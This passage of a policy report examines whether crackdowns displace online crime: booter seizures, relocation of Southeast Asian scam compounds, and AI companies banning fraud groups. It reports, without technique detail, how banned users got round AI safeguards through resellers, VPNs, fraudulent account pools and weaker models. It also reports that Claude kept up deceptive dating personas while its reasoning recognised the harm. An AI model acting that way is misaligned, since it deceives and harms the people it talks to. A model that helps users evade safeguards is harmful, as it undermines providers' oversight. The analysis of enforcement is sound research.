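Attacks fell by 20 to 40% worldwide after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. CAIDA (2024), an internet research group, also saw small dips after the first wave and judged the overall impact limited. Visits to the seized booters stayed low while attacks recovered, so customers must have gone elsewhere or found other methods. The two largest booters had survived but didn't grow unusually fast after the first wave. Much of the recovery came from small new booters.

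Because this operation was worldwide and the researchers counted attacks everywhere, their total already includes any displacement between countries. But there was no unaffected group of countries to compare with, so it is hard to separate the effect of the seizures from the dip in attacks that often occurs around Christmas. Vu and colleagues estimated the change after the December 2022 seizures and the change around Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

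| Source of attack counts | After the seizures of December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (academic sensors) | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot (academic sensors) | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout (security company), attacks typical of booters | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | −9%, not significant |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much in 2021, when there were no seizures, as in 2022. Only AmpPot shows a large difference between the two years. Vu and colleagues accept that the 20 to 40% fall may be an upper limit that includes a Christmas effect. The seizures probably did reduce attacks, since all four sources show a significant fall in 2022 and only two show one in 2021, but the reduction may have been much smaller than 20 to 40%.

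Booters may again have moved out of American reach. In the first wave, 43 of the 49 domains (88%) were registered in the United States, compared with 9 of 13 (69%) in the second. This difference could be chance, because the second wave had so few domains that two more American registrations would have raised its share to 85%. Moving a domain is also cheap and does not by itself change who gets attacked.

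Only 37% of visits to the seized sites came from the United States, and the rest came from all over the world. Few visitors hid their location. An American seizure therefore disrupted customers in many countries at once, which is why its benefits spread. British police set up fake booters to add to the disruption. These attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and warned people who registered that they had been dealing with the police. Fake booters work like the hidden trackers in American cars, as long as customers can't tell which booters are fake.

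### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement in physical places for decades. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. It found displacement in 26% of observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. When crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

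One explanation is that much crime depends on a particular opportunity. Ife and colleagues give the example of a window regularly left open. A burglar who finds it shut may not find another one open nearby, and looking for one takes time and attracts attention. Another is that police near a crime hot spot can also deter crime in the surrounding streets, because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols end. Something similar happened with booters. A quarrel in an online game gives someone a reason to attack one particular person, and customers of a surviving booter couldn't be sure that it wouldn't be taken down next.

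But the review's findings may not apply to crime that crosses borders. Evaluators of local measures usually look for displacement in the adjoining area, which makes sense for burglars who travel on foot but would miss an online offender who switches to targets on another continent. Online offenders also don't have to travel, so they can try many targets in an afternoon. And even if displacement and diffusion are found equally often, they may not cancel out, because a few large displacements could outweigh many small benefits.

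### How far attacks on computers resemble fraud

The most important difference between booter attacks and fraud is the offender's goal. A booter's customer usually wants to hit a specific person, while a scammer wants money and will take it from anyone who can be persuaded to pay. If targeting people in Taiwan becomes unprofitable, scammers can target people in Brazil instead. Fraud should therefore move between countries more readily than attacks on gamers do, and the booter studies probably understate how much displacement a national rule against fraud would cause.

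The treaty study may be a closer parallel. Its attacks date from before booters dominated the market. HKUST describes banks, telephone companies and other financial firms as key targets of DDoS attacks, which suggests that many attackers were after money. An extortionist who gives up on a bank in one country can threaten a bank in another. This may be why the treaty study found displacement and the booter studies mostly did not, although the treaty study's evidence is more fragile.

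Other differences make fraud less mobile than DDoS attacks. A scammer entering a new market may need language skills, conversations with victims and local bank accounts, none of which a DDoS attack requires. Persuading a victim can take weeks of someone's time, whereas a typical booter attack takes a few clicks to start and lasts five to ten minutes. However, a national rule against fraud can free scammers to spend those working hours elsewhere, while closing one target to a booter's customer frees no comparable time.

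Scammers are also likely to be harder to discourage. Many booter customers believe what they do is legal, so an ad can change their minds, but the organisers of a fake investment scheme already know it is a crime. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed booter operators. LockBit, a group that extorted money by locking victims' files, resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it.

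The two crimes are most alike in how they are supplied. Small booters resell attacks from a few large ones, and scammers in many countries rent the same phishing tools. Payment companies matter to both crimes. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts that belonged to booters. Their revenue dropped sharply, and they then switched to cryptocurrency. If police seized a phishing service with customers in 50 countries, victims in all 50 might benefit, much as Russian targets did after Hackforums closed its booter section. The booter seizures suggest that the relief might last only weeks unless police repeated the seizures, and that the service would then look for a host in a country whose police don't cooperate.

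## Field reports on the relocation of scam compounds

To close a scam compound, police have to clear buildings that may hold thousands of workers, whereas they can close a booter by seizing its web address. Governments in Southeast Asia have carried out several waves of such raids on compounds since 2022. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), human rights groups and journalists report that many operators then moved, first to other provinces and later to other countries. Their reports describe where offenders work but contain little information on whether victims' losses moved too.

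### Crackdowns and reported moves

Cambodia launched a campaign against scam operations on 18 September 2022, according to Global Anti-Scam Organization's *Job Ads for Rampant Scam Centers on the Rise*. After a raid in Kandal province, which borders Vietnam, Thai police suggested gangs might be leaving the original hotspots of Sihanoukville and Poipet because of tougher investigations, VOD English reported. In September 2023, Jeremy Douglas of UNODC said enforcement operations in the Philippines had caused "a partial displacement", with criminals moving infrastructure to places where they saw an opportunity, according to Scoop's *ASEAN, China, And UNODC Agree To A Plan Of Action*.

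In July 2024, UNODC told UN News (2024) that compounds would move to another country if one government acted alone. At that time, it saw only small operations in South America and Africa. By April 2025, UNODC was reporting in *Inflection Point* that police pressure was displacing compounds in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines into other parts of the region. The report also listed raids on Asian-led centres in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* (2025).

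Two bigger crackdowns followed. Cambodia began a new campaign in July 2025, and in October Myanmar's military raided KK Park, a huge compound near the Thai border. In July 2026 UNODC concluded that the pressure had moved operations without dismantling them. Poppy McPherson reported for Reuters that gangs were leaving countries such as Myanmar and Laos for Timor-Leste, Pacific island states and parts of Africa.

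According to The Diplomat (2025), UNODC's *Inflection Point* avoided the subject of local elites who profit from the compounds because the agency relies on the cooperation of its member states. The omission affects how to read the word "crackdown", because if officials warn the gang before a raid, the compound may move without much disruption to its business.

### How much Cambodia closed

Mahtani (2026), in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, describes luxury towers above the Mekong where Cambodia's raids left entire floors deserted. In August 2026 the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding more than 3,400 suspects (CNA, *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). It also claimed that no compounds remained. But it has not published a full list of the sites it raided (CNA, *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as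 critics question crackdown's effectiveness*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the total.

Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026), which covers July 2025 to the end of April 2026, contradicts the official account. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 73 survivors from 16 countries whom gangs had held in compounds during the crackdown. They also found plans in which casinos declared that they owned buildings used as compounds. Of the 86 compounds Amnesty has identified, it found evidence of state intervention at 24 and of mass releases or escapes at seven more. It found evidence of neither at the other 55, or 64%. Amnesty also interviewed people who had suffered abuse at three places after police had intervened there and left.

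The true number of interventions may be higher than 24, because Amnesty can miss a raid that none of its interviewees saw and no official announced. The figure of 86 compounds is a running total, and some of the 33 that Amnesty added from its new research may have existed all along. News reports such as The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) compared 86 with 53 a year earlier, which makes it look as if the industry grew by more than half during the crackdown.

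The interviews are better evidence of movement inside Cambodia. One survivor recalled that managers said the police were coming, then bused the workers into the mountains. Testimony like this supports Amnesty's inference that somebody warned the managers, since they left before the police arrived.

The Straits Times reported signs that compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that police records and job ads also place the bosses in hotels, restaurants and flats. Splitting makes any count of sites nearly useless. If a compound with 1,000 workers breaks up into 50 flats of 20, the government can truthfully report one closure and no remaining compound, while a researcher could report 50 new sites, even though the number of people running scams has not changed.

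This may reconcile Cambodia's claim of success with its continuing raids. On 22 September 2026, less than four weeks after the government declared the compounds gone, police in Phnom Penh let journalists try image-manipulation software after another operation against scam centres. Prime Minister Hun Manet had promised in July to make the country "not worth staying" in for scammers, according to South China Morning Post's *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia ‘not worth staying’ for scammers* (2026). That goal would be met even if gangs only moved across the border into Vietnam.

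### Satellite images of Myanmar

Few outsiders can visit the compounds in Myanmar, so researchers study them with satellite images, social media posts and videos they can geolocate. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) lists 137 suspected sites, mostly in Myanmar. It rates nine as certain, nine as almost certain and 34 as likely. The other 85 are only possible sites or places Myanmar Witness is monitoring. A site counts as certain only if an official source confirms it, which may never happen for a compound under official protection.

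The movement out of KK Park is unusually well documented. The news agency AFP reported that a few hundred people left during the raid and arrived on 23 October 2025 at a compound three kilometres away. Myanmar Witness examined images that allegedly show this move and matched them to the area. Scherling (2026) reports in *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* that a KK Park worker told The New York Times her employer had already rented a new building in the nearby town of Myawaddy. So at least some of the workforce moved because of the raid, but only a few kilometres and within Myanmar.

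The evidence about Qingsong Park, a more secluded site in the same district, is weaker. Satellite images show that it grew substantially between 23 April and 24 November 2025, and media reports named it as a destination for people from KK Park. But almost six of those seven months came before the raid. The builders may have been preparing for a crackdown, as Myanmar Witness suggests, or the site may have been growing anyway, and two images are not enough to tell which.

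Other sites hardly changed. Apollo Campus showed no clear sign of a shutdown between February 2025 and March 2026, and Huanya Park gained new roofs. After Thailand cut electricity to compounds across the border, operators installed Starlink satellite terminals. In March 2026 Thai authorities found internet cables running under the border river. These are cases of adaptation, because the offenders kept working in the same place.

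Job ads suggest moves over longer distances. After the raids in Myanmar, recruiters who had advertised jobs there switched to advertising jobs in Cambodia. One TikTok account did so in January 2026, six months into Cambodia's own crackdown. If the ads reflect where gangs wanted staff, that crackdown had not yet deterred them. But the ads don't prove that any compound moved, because the same recruiters may have been supplying both countries for years.

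### Relocation, hedging and growth

Benedikt Hofmann, UNODC's acting regional representative, said in April 2025 that the spread reflected both "a natural expansion as the industry grows" and "a hedging against future risks" in case the disruption in Southeast Asia continued. Natural expansion would have happened without any raids, so it isn't displacement. Hedging is harder to classify, because a gang that opens a reserve site abroad is reacting to enforcement even if the police never raid its main one.

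A half-hearted crackdown can be worse than none if it leads gangs to hedge by opening sites abroad. Suppose a gang with 1,000 workers in Cambodia fears a raid and opens a second site with 200 workers in Timor-Leste. If the raid never comes, the threat has added 200 workers abroad and removed none at home. The leakage rate can't be calculated because the fall at home is zero.

The strength of the evidence varies across police cases from outside the main hubs. The cases in the table come from Le, The Star's *UN researchers warn that Asian scam operations are spreading* (2025) and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a briefing by a body that advises the US Congress.

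| Place and date | What investigators found | Link to Southeast Asia's compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, late 2023 | More than 40 Malaysians whom a gang had forced to commit fraud | The gang was based in Taiwan |
| Nigeria, December 2024 | 148 Chinese nationals, who had trained hundreds of Nigerians | The organisers' nationality and methods |
| Sri Lanka, January–May 2026 | More than 1,000 foreigners, arrested over alleged cybercrime | Officials and researchers say syndicates left Cambodia and Myanmar |
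| Vietnam, June–October 2026 | 88 foreigners, charged over romance scams run from a rented hotel | The gang's equipment and data came from Cambodia |

The Vietnamese case is the clearest example of relocation, because police traced equipment across the border to a group that rented its hotel 11 months after Cambodia's crackdown began. The group targeted people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea. It avoided Vietnamese victims and staff to escape the notice of local police. The case shows that the offenders moved, but there is no sign that they began targeting different people.

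Crackdowns elsewhere may plausibly have driven scam operations to Sri Lanka, but the arrests there don't prove it. Researchers also mention the country's relaxed visa rules and good telecommunications, which would attract a growing industry as well as a fleeing one. The large crackdowns of 2025 came too late to have caused the cases in Peru and Nigeria, or the centres linked to Chinese nationals that came to light in Angola, Namibia and Zambia from early 2024. Earlier raids could have contributed.

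Some of the apparent spread may not be new. China's government claimed that by 2017 it had identified scam operations run by Chinese and Taiwanese nationals in at least 40 countries, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (2026). Most overseas operations have been outposts under a single leadership team, whereas compounds in Southeast Asia have a landlord who rents space to many gangs. An outpost in Zambia is therefore weak evidence that a compound has moved there.

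The consultancy also found that several countries had cases before the pandemic but none after 2020. Gangs may have left because the police were effective, or the police may have stopped looking. Every count of arrests abroad is similarly ambiguous, since authorities who have just been warned about fleeing syndicates are likely to search harder. Some centres may also have no connection to the compounds. CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global* describes one in Ghana that forced Nigerians to defraud Western women and may have been a copycat.

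Southeast Asia remains the centre of the industry. In February 2026 the UN human rights office said nearly three-quarters of scam operations were in the Mekong region, according to Arab News' *UN urges scam center clampdown amid ‘staggering’ abuses*. The US commission reports that, as of March 2025, about 26% of people trafficked into scam centres had gone to places outside Southeast Asia. The first figure is a share of sites and the second a share of people, so they can't be combined to show a trend, but neither is evidence that most of the industry has left.

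### Whether victims lost less

The available estimates do not show that losses fell after the crackdowns. UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) gives UNODC's range for 2025 as $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The later estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand, but that probably explains little of the increase, since Australians reported losing only A$2.18 billion. A change in method could explain more of it.

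Even a real increase in losses would not show that the raids failed, because losses might have grown faster without them. It is also too early to judge Cambodia's campaign by annual figures. The 2025 estimates predate the government's more aggressive action in early 2026, when it reportedly intervened at 190 suspected sites (Humanity Research Consultancy, *The Scam Compounds Brief*, 2026).

Fraud losses in Taiwan fell by 71% between August 2024 and July 2026, according to police figures. Taiwan was also tightening its rules on ads during those two years. Some of the improvement that its government credits to those rules may instead be due to raids on scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, and nobody has separated the two effects.

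The best evidence that victims in one country have replaced victims in another comes from China. Chinese-speaking gangs used to target mainly Chinese speakers. In March 2021 China's police ministry released a video of arrested scammers chanting "Chinese don't scam Chinese", and a few months later the country's highest court issued an opinion on fraud against people inside China that did not mention foreign victims. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, some gangs adopted the slogan as a motto, and gangs began to switch to foreigners almost immediately, having concluded that scamming Americans would bring in more money at less risk.

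This fits the model in which offenders choose between countries, and it is displacement in the full sense because the harm itself moved. It began well before ChatGPT, so language models did not start it. The commission gives no figures for losses in China, which are needed to calculate a leakage rate. Its job is also to look for threats from China. Americans' larger savings gave gangs another reason to switch.

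China's later arrests may have continued the relocation, this time back into China. Chinese prosecutors charged about 78,000 people with online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before. Ordinary participants usually serve a few months to a few years in prison, then come home with a criminal record and few skills besides fraud. Some now run small operations from flats in Chinese cities and target only foreigners, who almost never complain to the Chinese police. The commission counts at least 40 such court cases and believes many more go undetected.

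### What happens to the workers

Workers suffer much of the harm when a compound moves. Winta, whom traffickers had brought from East Africa when she was 16, told Amnesty that her captors handcuffed her to a chair, made her stand for two days and beat her before moving her to another site to avoid the police. The captors eventually abandoned her and others at night. She said that when police came, the officers threatened to take her back to the compound.

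Amnesty acknowledges that the Cambodian crackdown released thousands from slavery. But the authorities had not recognised any of Amnesty's 73 interviewees as trafficking victims, although Amnesty judged that all of them qualified. Some people who got out slept on the streets or ended up in overcrowded immigration centres, and in some cases police extorted money from them. The UN human rights office wants governments to pass laws that protect trafficked people from punishment for crimes they were forced to commit (UN Geneva, 2026).

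Neglecting these workers also makes it easier for the gangs to recover. Cambodia reported that more than 210,000 foreigners linked to scam operations had left since mid-2025, while thousands more were stuck there without passports or money, according to Humanity Research Consultancy. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work on Cambodia for USAID, told Le that bosses were trying to recruit stranded workers because they already knew how to run the scams. Some Ugandans who got home fell into debt, then took jobs with Chinese scam bosses in Madagascar who offered large joining bonuses.

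Under the call-centre model, a crackdown displaces fraud when it releases a scarce resource, and here it has released trained staff. Giving these workers tickets home, papers and help with debts would be humanitarian, and it could also leave fewer recruits for gangs that want to start again in another country.

The new labour market includes willing recruits as well as trafficking victims. Analysts who monitor recruitment channels on Telegram see more people posting CVs that list the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. If volunteers are replacing captives, abuse of workers may decline even while the fraud continues.

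### How AI changes staffing and movement

AI has greatly increased how many people one worker can contact. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficking victim forced to work in a compound, told the Associated Press that AI let him target about 50,000 people in a month, Scherling reports. Gangs could use this capacity to run the same fraud with fewer workers, but so far most seem to have kept their workers and defrauded more people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, using UNODC's research, found that AI mainly makes human scammers more effective and has not reduced trafficking into the compounds. Gangs even use it to write more convincing fake job ads and find vulnerable people on social media.

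AI has probably lowered the language barrier for scam compounds without removing it. A Kenyan held in KK Park used ChatGPT to pose as a cattle rancher in Texas and a soybean producer in Alabama, complete with local expressions. But Koroleva reports that the industry has been advertising for people who speak German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian. Gangs would have little reason to look for them if a model could do the whole job. They may need fluent speakers for phone calls or to check what the model writes.

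Gangs also still need people to act as the visible front of a scam. Compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia advertise for "AI models", usually women, to do this on video calls. An October 2026 ad offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for what appeared to be similar work in Pakistan. By comparison, Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese scam investigator, told Le that setting up a whole 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000.

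That low cost helps explain why small groups can move so easily. In the advertising model, a scammer entered a new country only if the expected profit exceeded the cost of setting up there, and $4,000 is small compared with the nearly $2 million that the group in the Vietnamese hotel allegedly took. But Hieu attributes the change mainly to a market in services. Scammers can now buy scripts, stolen data and money laundering on Telegram, and second-hand phones and computers are cheap. AI probably helps a small team do work that once needed a compound. But police raids also gave gangs a strong reason to become smaller, and no study has separated the two effects.

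AI tools may also make gangs dependent on suppliers in other countries. Former workers from compounds in Myanmar told Reuters in 2025 that ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most. A gang can move its phones from Cambodia to Vietnam overnight, but if it still relies on ChatGPT, OpenAI can close its accounts in either country.

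## Whether restrictions on AI models move fraudsters to other models

A fraud group that an AI company bans may open new accounts, buy access from a reseller or use another model. If it goes on defrauding the same people, it has adapted, and the ban helps victims only if the new tool is worse or the switch delays the group. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described several fraud groups they banned in 2025 and 2026, but the companies seldom know what those groups did next.

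### Fraud groups that lost their accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. The group used it to write social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims to pay for a series of "missions". ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI banned the accounts. The group's messages suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

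OpenAI found another group, probably in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, through a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams that the group ran at the same time. The group used ChatGPT to produce messages, forged passports and legal notices, and a fake trading screen. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. OpenAI does not say whether the group tried to do so.

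Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation that relied on Claude. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas, which it passed off to American users as real people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 personas, who talked to at least 25,000 people. Writing that many messages by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours a day. The studio also recruited some real people, roughly one for every three personas, mainly for video calls and other tasks that Claude could not do.

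Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and alerted Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. The studio had used those models for separate tasks, such as suggesting replies to its human workers and making profile pictures, so it already had experience with other suppliers when it lost access to Claude.

A banned group also keeps any software the model has already written. Anthropic acknowledges this about a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence service. The ban interrupted the consultant's work but did not switch off the system, which runs on other models. The dating studio had also built its apps with Claude, so it needed a replacement only for the conversations.

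Unlike advertiser verification in Taiwan, these bans apply wherever the victims live, so they give scammers no reason to avoid particular countries. Harm could still move between countries if the replacement model is better in some languages than in others. A group whose new model writes poor Indonesian but good English might start targeting Americans instead. Neither company reports a case of this.

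### What banned users did next

The clearest evidence of what users do after a restriction comes from kinds of misuse other than fraud. The first case in the table comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the second from OpenAI's February 2026 report, and the rest from Anthropic. Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese AI developers that were using Claude's answers to train their own models.

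| User | Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operation "A2Z" | OpenAI banned it in 2024 | In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation linked to the same actor |
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Developer of an AI service for virologists | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 | The developer was back within days and sent sensitive requests to more permissive models |
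| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool |
| Zhipu | Safeguards on Claude Fable hampered its work | Staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model |

The Zhipu case is the best evidence that a restriction caused the switch, because the employees chose the other models specifically for their weaker safeguards. The A2Z case is less clear, since the actor may have been using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all along. OpenAI linked the activity on the two companies' models only because Anthropic had published its findings.

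Fraud groups may behave differently from the users in the table, most of whom had a company or a state behind them. A small scam team has less money and expertise for getting round a ban. But a less capable model is enough for its work, so it has more models to choose from.

The sightings don't show how often banned users return, because a provider notices them only if they come back to it or another company exposes them. OpenAI can't tell a scammer who gives up from one who moves to an open-weight model, since both stop logging in. OpenAI reported bans of Cambodian scam networks in October 2025 (*Scam operations*, 2025) and again in February and July 2026. Some of these could be the same people with new accounts.

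Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from AI companies' reports on banned accounts, because the reports mostly don't show what users did after they were banned, and they count accounts rather than victims' losses. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That number is a poor guide to how many offenders there were, since a single organisation can hold thousands of accounts.

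WhatsApp may be better placed than OpenAI to find out whether OpenAI's ban reduced the Poipet group's scamming, because scammers need a way to reach victims whichever model they use. WhatsApp knew enough about the group to alert OpenAI, and it could check whether the group's phone numbers contacted fewer strangers after the ban. But it couldn't track any workers who changed numbers or moved to Telegram.

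### Restrictions by country

AI companies also refuse to serve some countries, but users there often gain access anyway. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese influence operators reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The dating studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers.

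Such workarounds can make misuse appear to have moved abroad. Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, used Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. A researcher who relied on account locations might conclude that the restriction on China had moved misuse to those two countries, when only the accounts' apparent location had changed.

A government that blocked a chatbot to stop fraud would also take it away from potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. This ratio overstates the chatbot's benefit, because one scammer's request may produce a message that goes to thousands of people, while a request to check a message usually protects one. Still, the block could increase losses at home if scammers can reach the service from abroad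 and residents can't.

### What makes another model good enough

The effect of banning a scam team from an AI model depends on how much less the team can steal with its next-best option. Suppose a team takes $10,000 a week from victims without AI, and $30,000 with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers. With an open-weight model it would take $28,000. If the provider bans the team and it switches to the open-weight model, victims save $2,000 a week. They would save $20,000 if the team stopped using AI altogether.

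The team might try to get back onto the hosted model instead. If each ban leaves it without AI for two days, victims save about $5,700 each time (2/7 × $20,000). More frequent bans save more, but only up to a point. With more than 18 bans a year, the team would do better to use the open-weight model permanently, and any further effort by the provider to detect it would achieve nothing. Leaving aside the one-off cost of switching, the substitute sets a ceiling:

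**most that bans can save = takings with the hosted model − takings with the best substitute**

The table shows how the ceiling falls as open-weight models improve. The team's yearly takings with the hosted model are $1.56 million.

| Weekly takings with the open-weight model | Most that bans can save in a year | Share of yearly takings |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $624,000 | 40% |
| $28,000 | $104,000 | 7% |
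| $30,000 | $0 | 0% |

Most fraud probably doesn't need a very capable model. Scammers in the OpenAI cases mainly wanted translations, short persuasive messages and simple images. A third Cambodian operation, which posed as American law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, used ChatGPT most often for translation. The dating studio used a weaker model to suggest replies for its human workers, so it evidently considered that model good enough for part of the same conversations.

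A romance scammer can probably manage with a weaker model, but in virology a weaker model is a real handicap. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude for work on dangerous bird flu viruses, but only through its weakest class of models, because the stronger ones blocked such requests. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got much less help as a result.

Hackers need more capable models than most fraudsters do, and many have found substitutes. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers supply access to hosted models through an API, the channel software uses to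 send requests to a model.

The NCSC's warning concerns hacking rather than fraud and does not show that bans drove the attackers to open models. The attackers may have chosen these models because they were cheap. But if the models can search a company's network for weaknesses, they can presumably write to a victim in fluent Japanese. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models and underground markets were selling models with their safeguards disabled.

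Price is unlikely to stop many scammers from switching models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* estimated a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email. At that rate, the dating studio's 2.36 million messages would have cost between $4,700 and $9,400, or less than 40 cents for each person it talked to. The real cost may have been several times higher, because long conversations cost more to process than single emails. But the studio charged people to keep chatting, so it could still have afforded a moderately more expensive model.

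Some groups nevertheless go to considerable trouble to use American models. The dating studio relied on resellers even though China's AI developers publish capable open-weight models, and the Chinese influence operators used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose ChatGPT. If American models wrote more convincing English, losing access would set these groups back, and restrictions could have a substantial effect. But resold access may be cheap because the reseller stole it, or the influence operators may have been familiar with ChatGPT.

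### How much AI adds to a scam

A ban can prevent at most the harm that AI adds to fraud. OpenAI concluded in its February 2026 report that AI-generated content did not seem to be the decisive factor in the scams and influence operations it examined. In one case, targeted ads appeared to play a large part in attracting victims to a fake dating agency. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's role, and it describes its evidence as fragmentary. The security company Sophos (2026) similarly concluded that AI adds scale and better language to deceptions that already worked.

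A model can greatly increase a fraud group's takings without making its messages more persuasive. If it lets each worker handle five times as many victims, takings could rise fivefold, provided the group can find enough people to contact.

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders from romance-baiting operations, also ran a blinded study in which participants held long-running conversations with a language model and with human operators. Participants complied with the model's requests 46% of the time and with the human operators' requests 18% of the time, and they trusted the model more. This suggests that AI can make people more likely to comply as well as save labour, at least while a scammer is building a relationship.

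The gap between the model's 46% success rate and the human operators' 18% is not a reliable estimate of how much a ban would reduce a gang's success. Agreeing to a request in a study is much easier than sending a stranger one's savings, and experienced scammers may be more persuasive than the study's human operators. The experiment also compares a model with people, while a banned group can usually switch to another model. A more useful experiment for judging bans would compare a leading hosted model with an open-weight model that a scam team could run itself. If participants complied with both at about the same rate, the ban would do little beyond delaying the group while it switched.

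### Whether bans are worth the effort

Critics argue that restricting a few providers can't achieve much while substitutes exist. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, accepts that the large AI companies are trying to build guardrails but predicts that these will fail in the long term because people can run smaller, cheaper open-source models on their own computers. Laws that bind the same companies face the same difficulty.

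Guardrails also miss some fraud on the companies' own models. The dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to what they thought were people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts.

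Supporters of bans can point out that companies hosting AI models can learn about their users. The Poipet group's ChatGPT accounts contained records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and conversations that referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI shared information from the case with the authorities, who might otherwise have needed a raid or an escaped worker to learn this. When a gang runs a model on its own computers, no AI company can see such evidence.

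A provider that bans a gang can no longer monitor it if the gang moves to an open-weight model. Delaying the ban would give investigators more evidence, but the gang would keep using the provider's model to defraud people. Providers can avoid part of this problem by passing the evidence to police before closing the accounts, if the police act on it quickly.

Bans can also affect many offenders at once when they share a supplier. Anthropic traced one set of accounts to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and found that accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from two other Chinese companies. Criminals also sell AI services to one another. The cases in Anthropic (2025) included synthetic identity services and a romance scam bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Closing such a service resembles seizing a booter, and the service may likewise come back,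 as the AI service for virologists did within days.

The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because the critics' prediction is about the long term. Bans cost providers little compared with running the models, so they can be worthwhile even if they only disrupt a gang for a few days or force it to use a slightly worse model. But the delay they cause will shrink as open-weight models improve. A bank that expects bans to reduce the number of convincing messages its customers receive should use that time to improve its payment checks, which a scammer still has to get past after changing models.

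## What carbon and pollution studies show about leakage

No study has measured a leakage rate for online fraud, but economists have estimated one for climate policy for more than two decades. When some countries make companies pay for the carbon dioxide they emit and others don't, part of the pollution may move to countries where emitting is free. In most models, the leakage rate, measured in emissions, is well below 100%, so the policy still reduces emissions worldwide. Fraud differs from carbon in ways that make these numbers hard to apply to it, but some of the reasoning behind them is still relevant.

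### How a carbon price can raise emissions elsewhere

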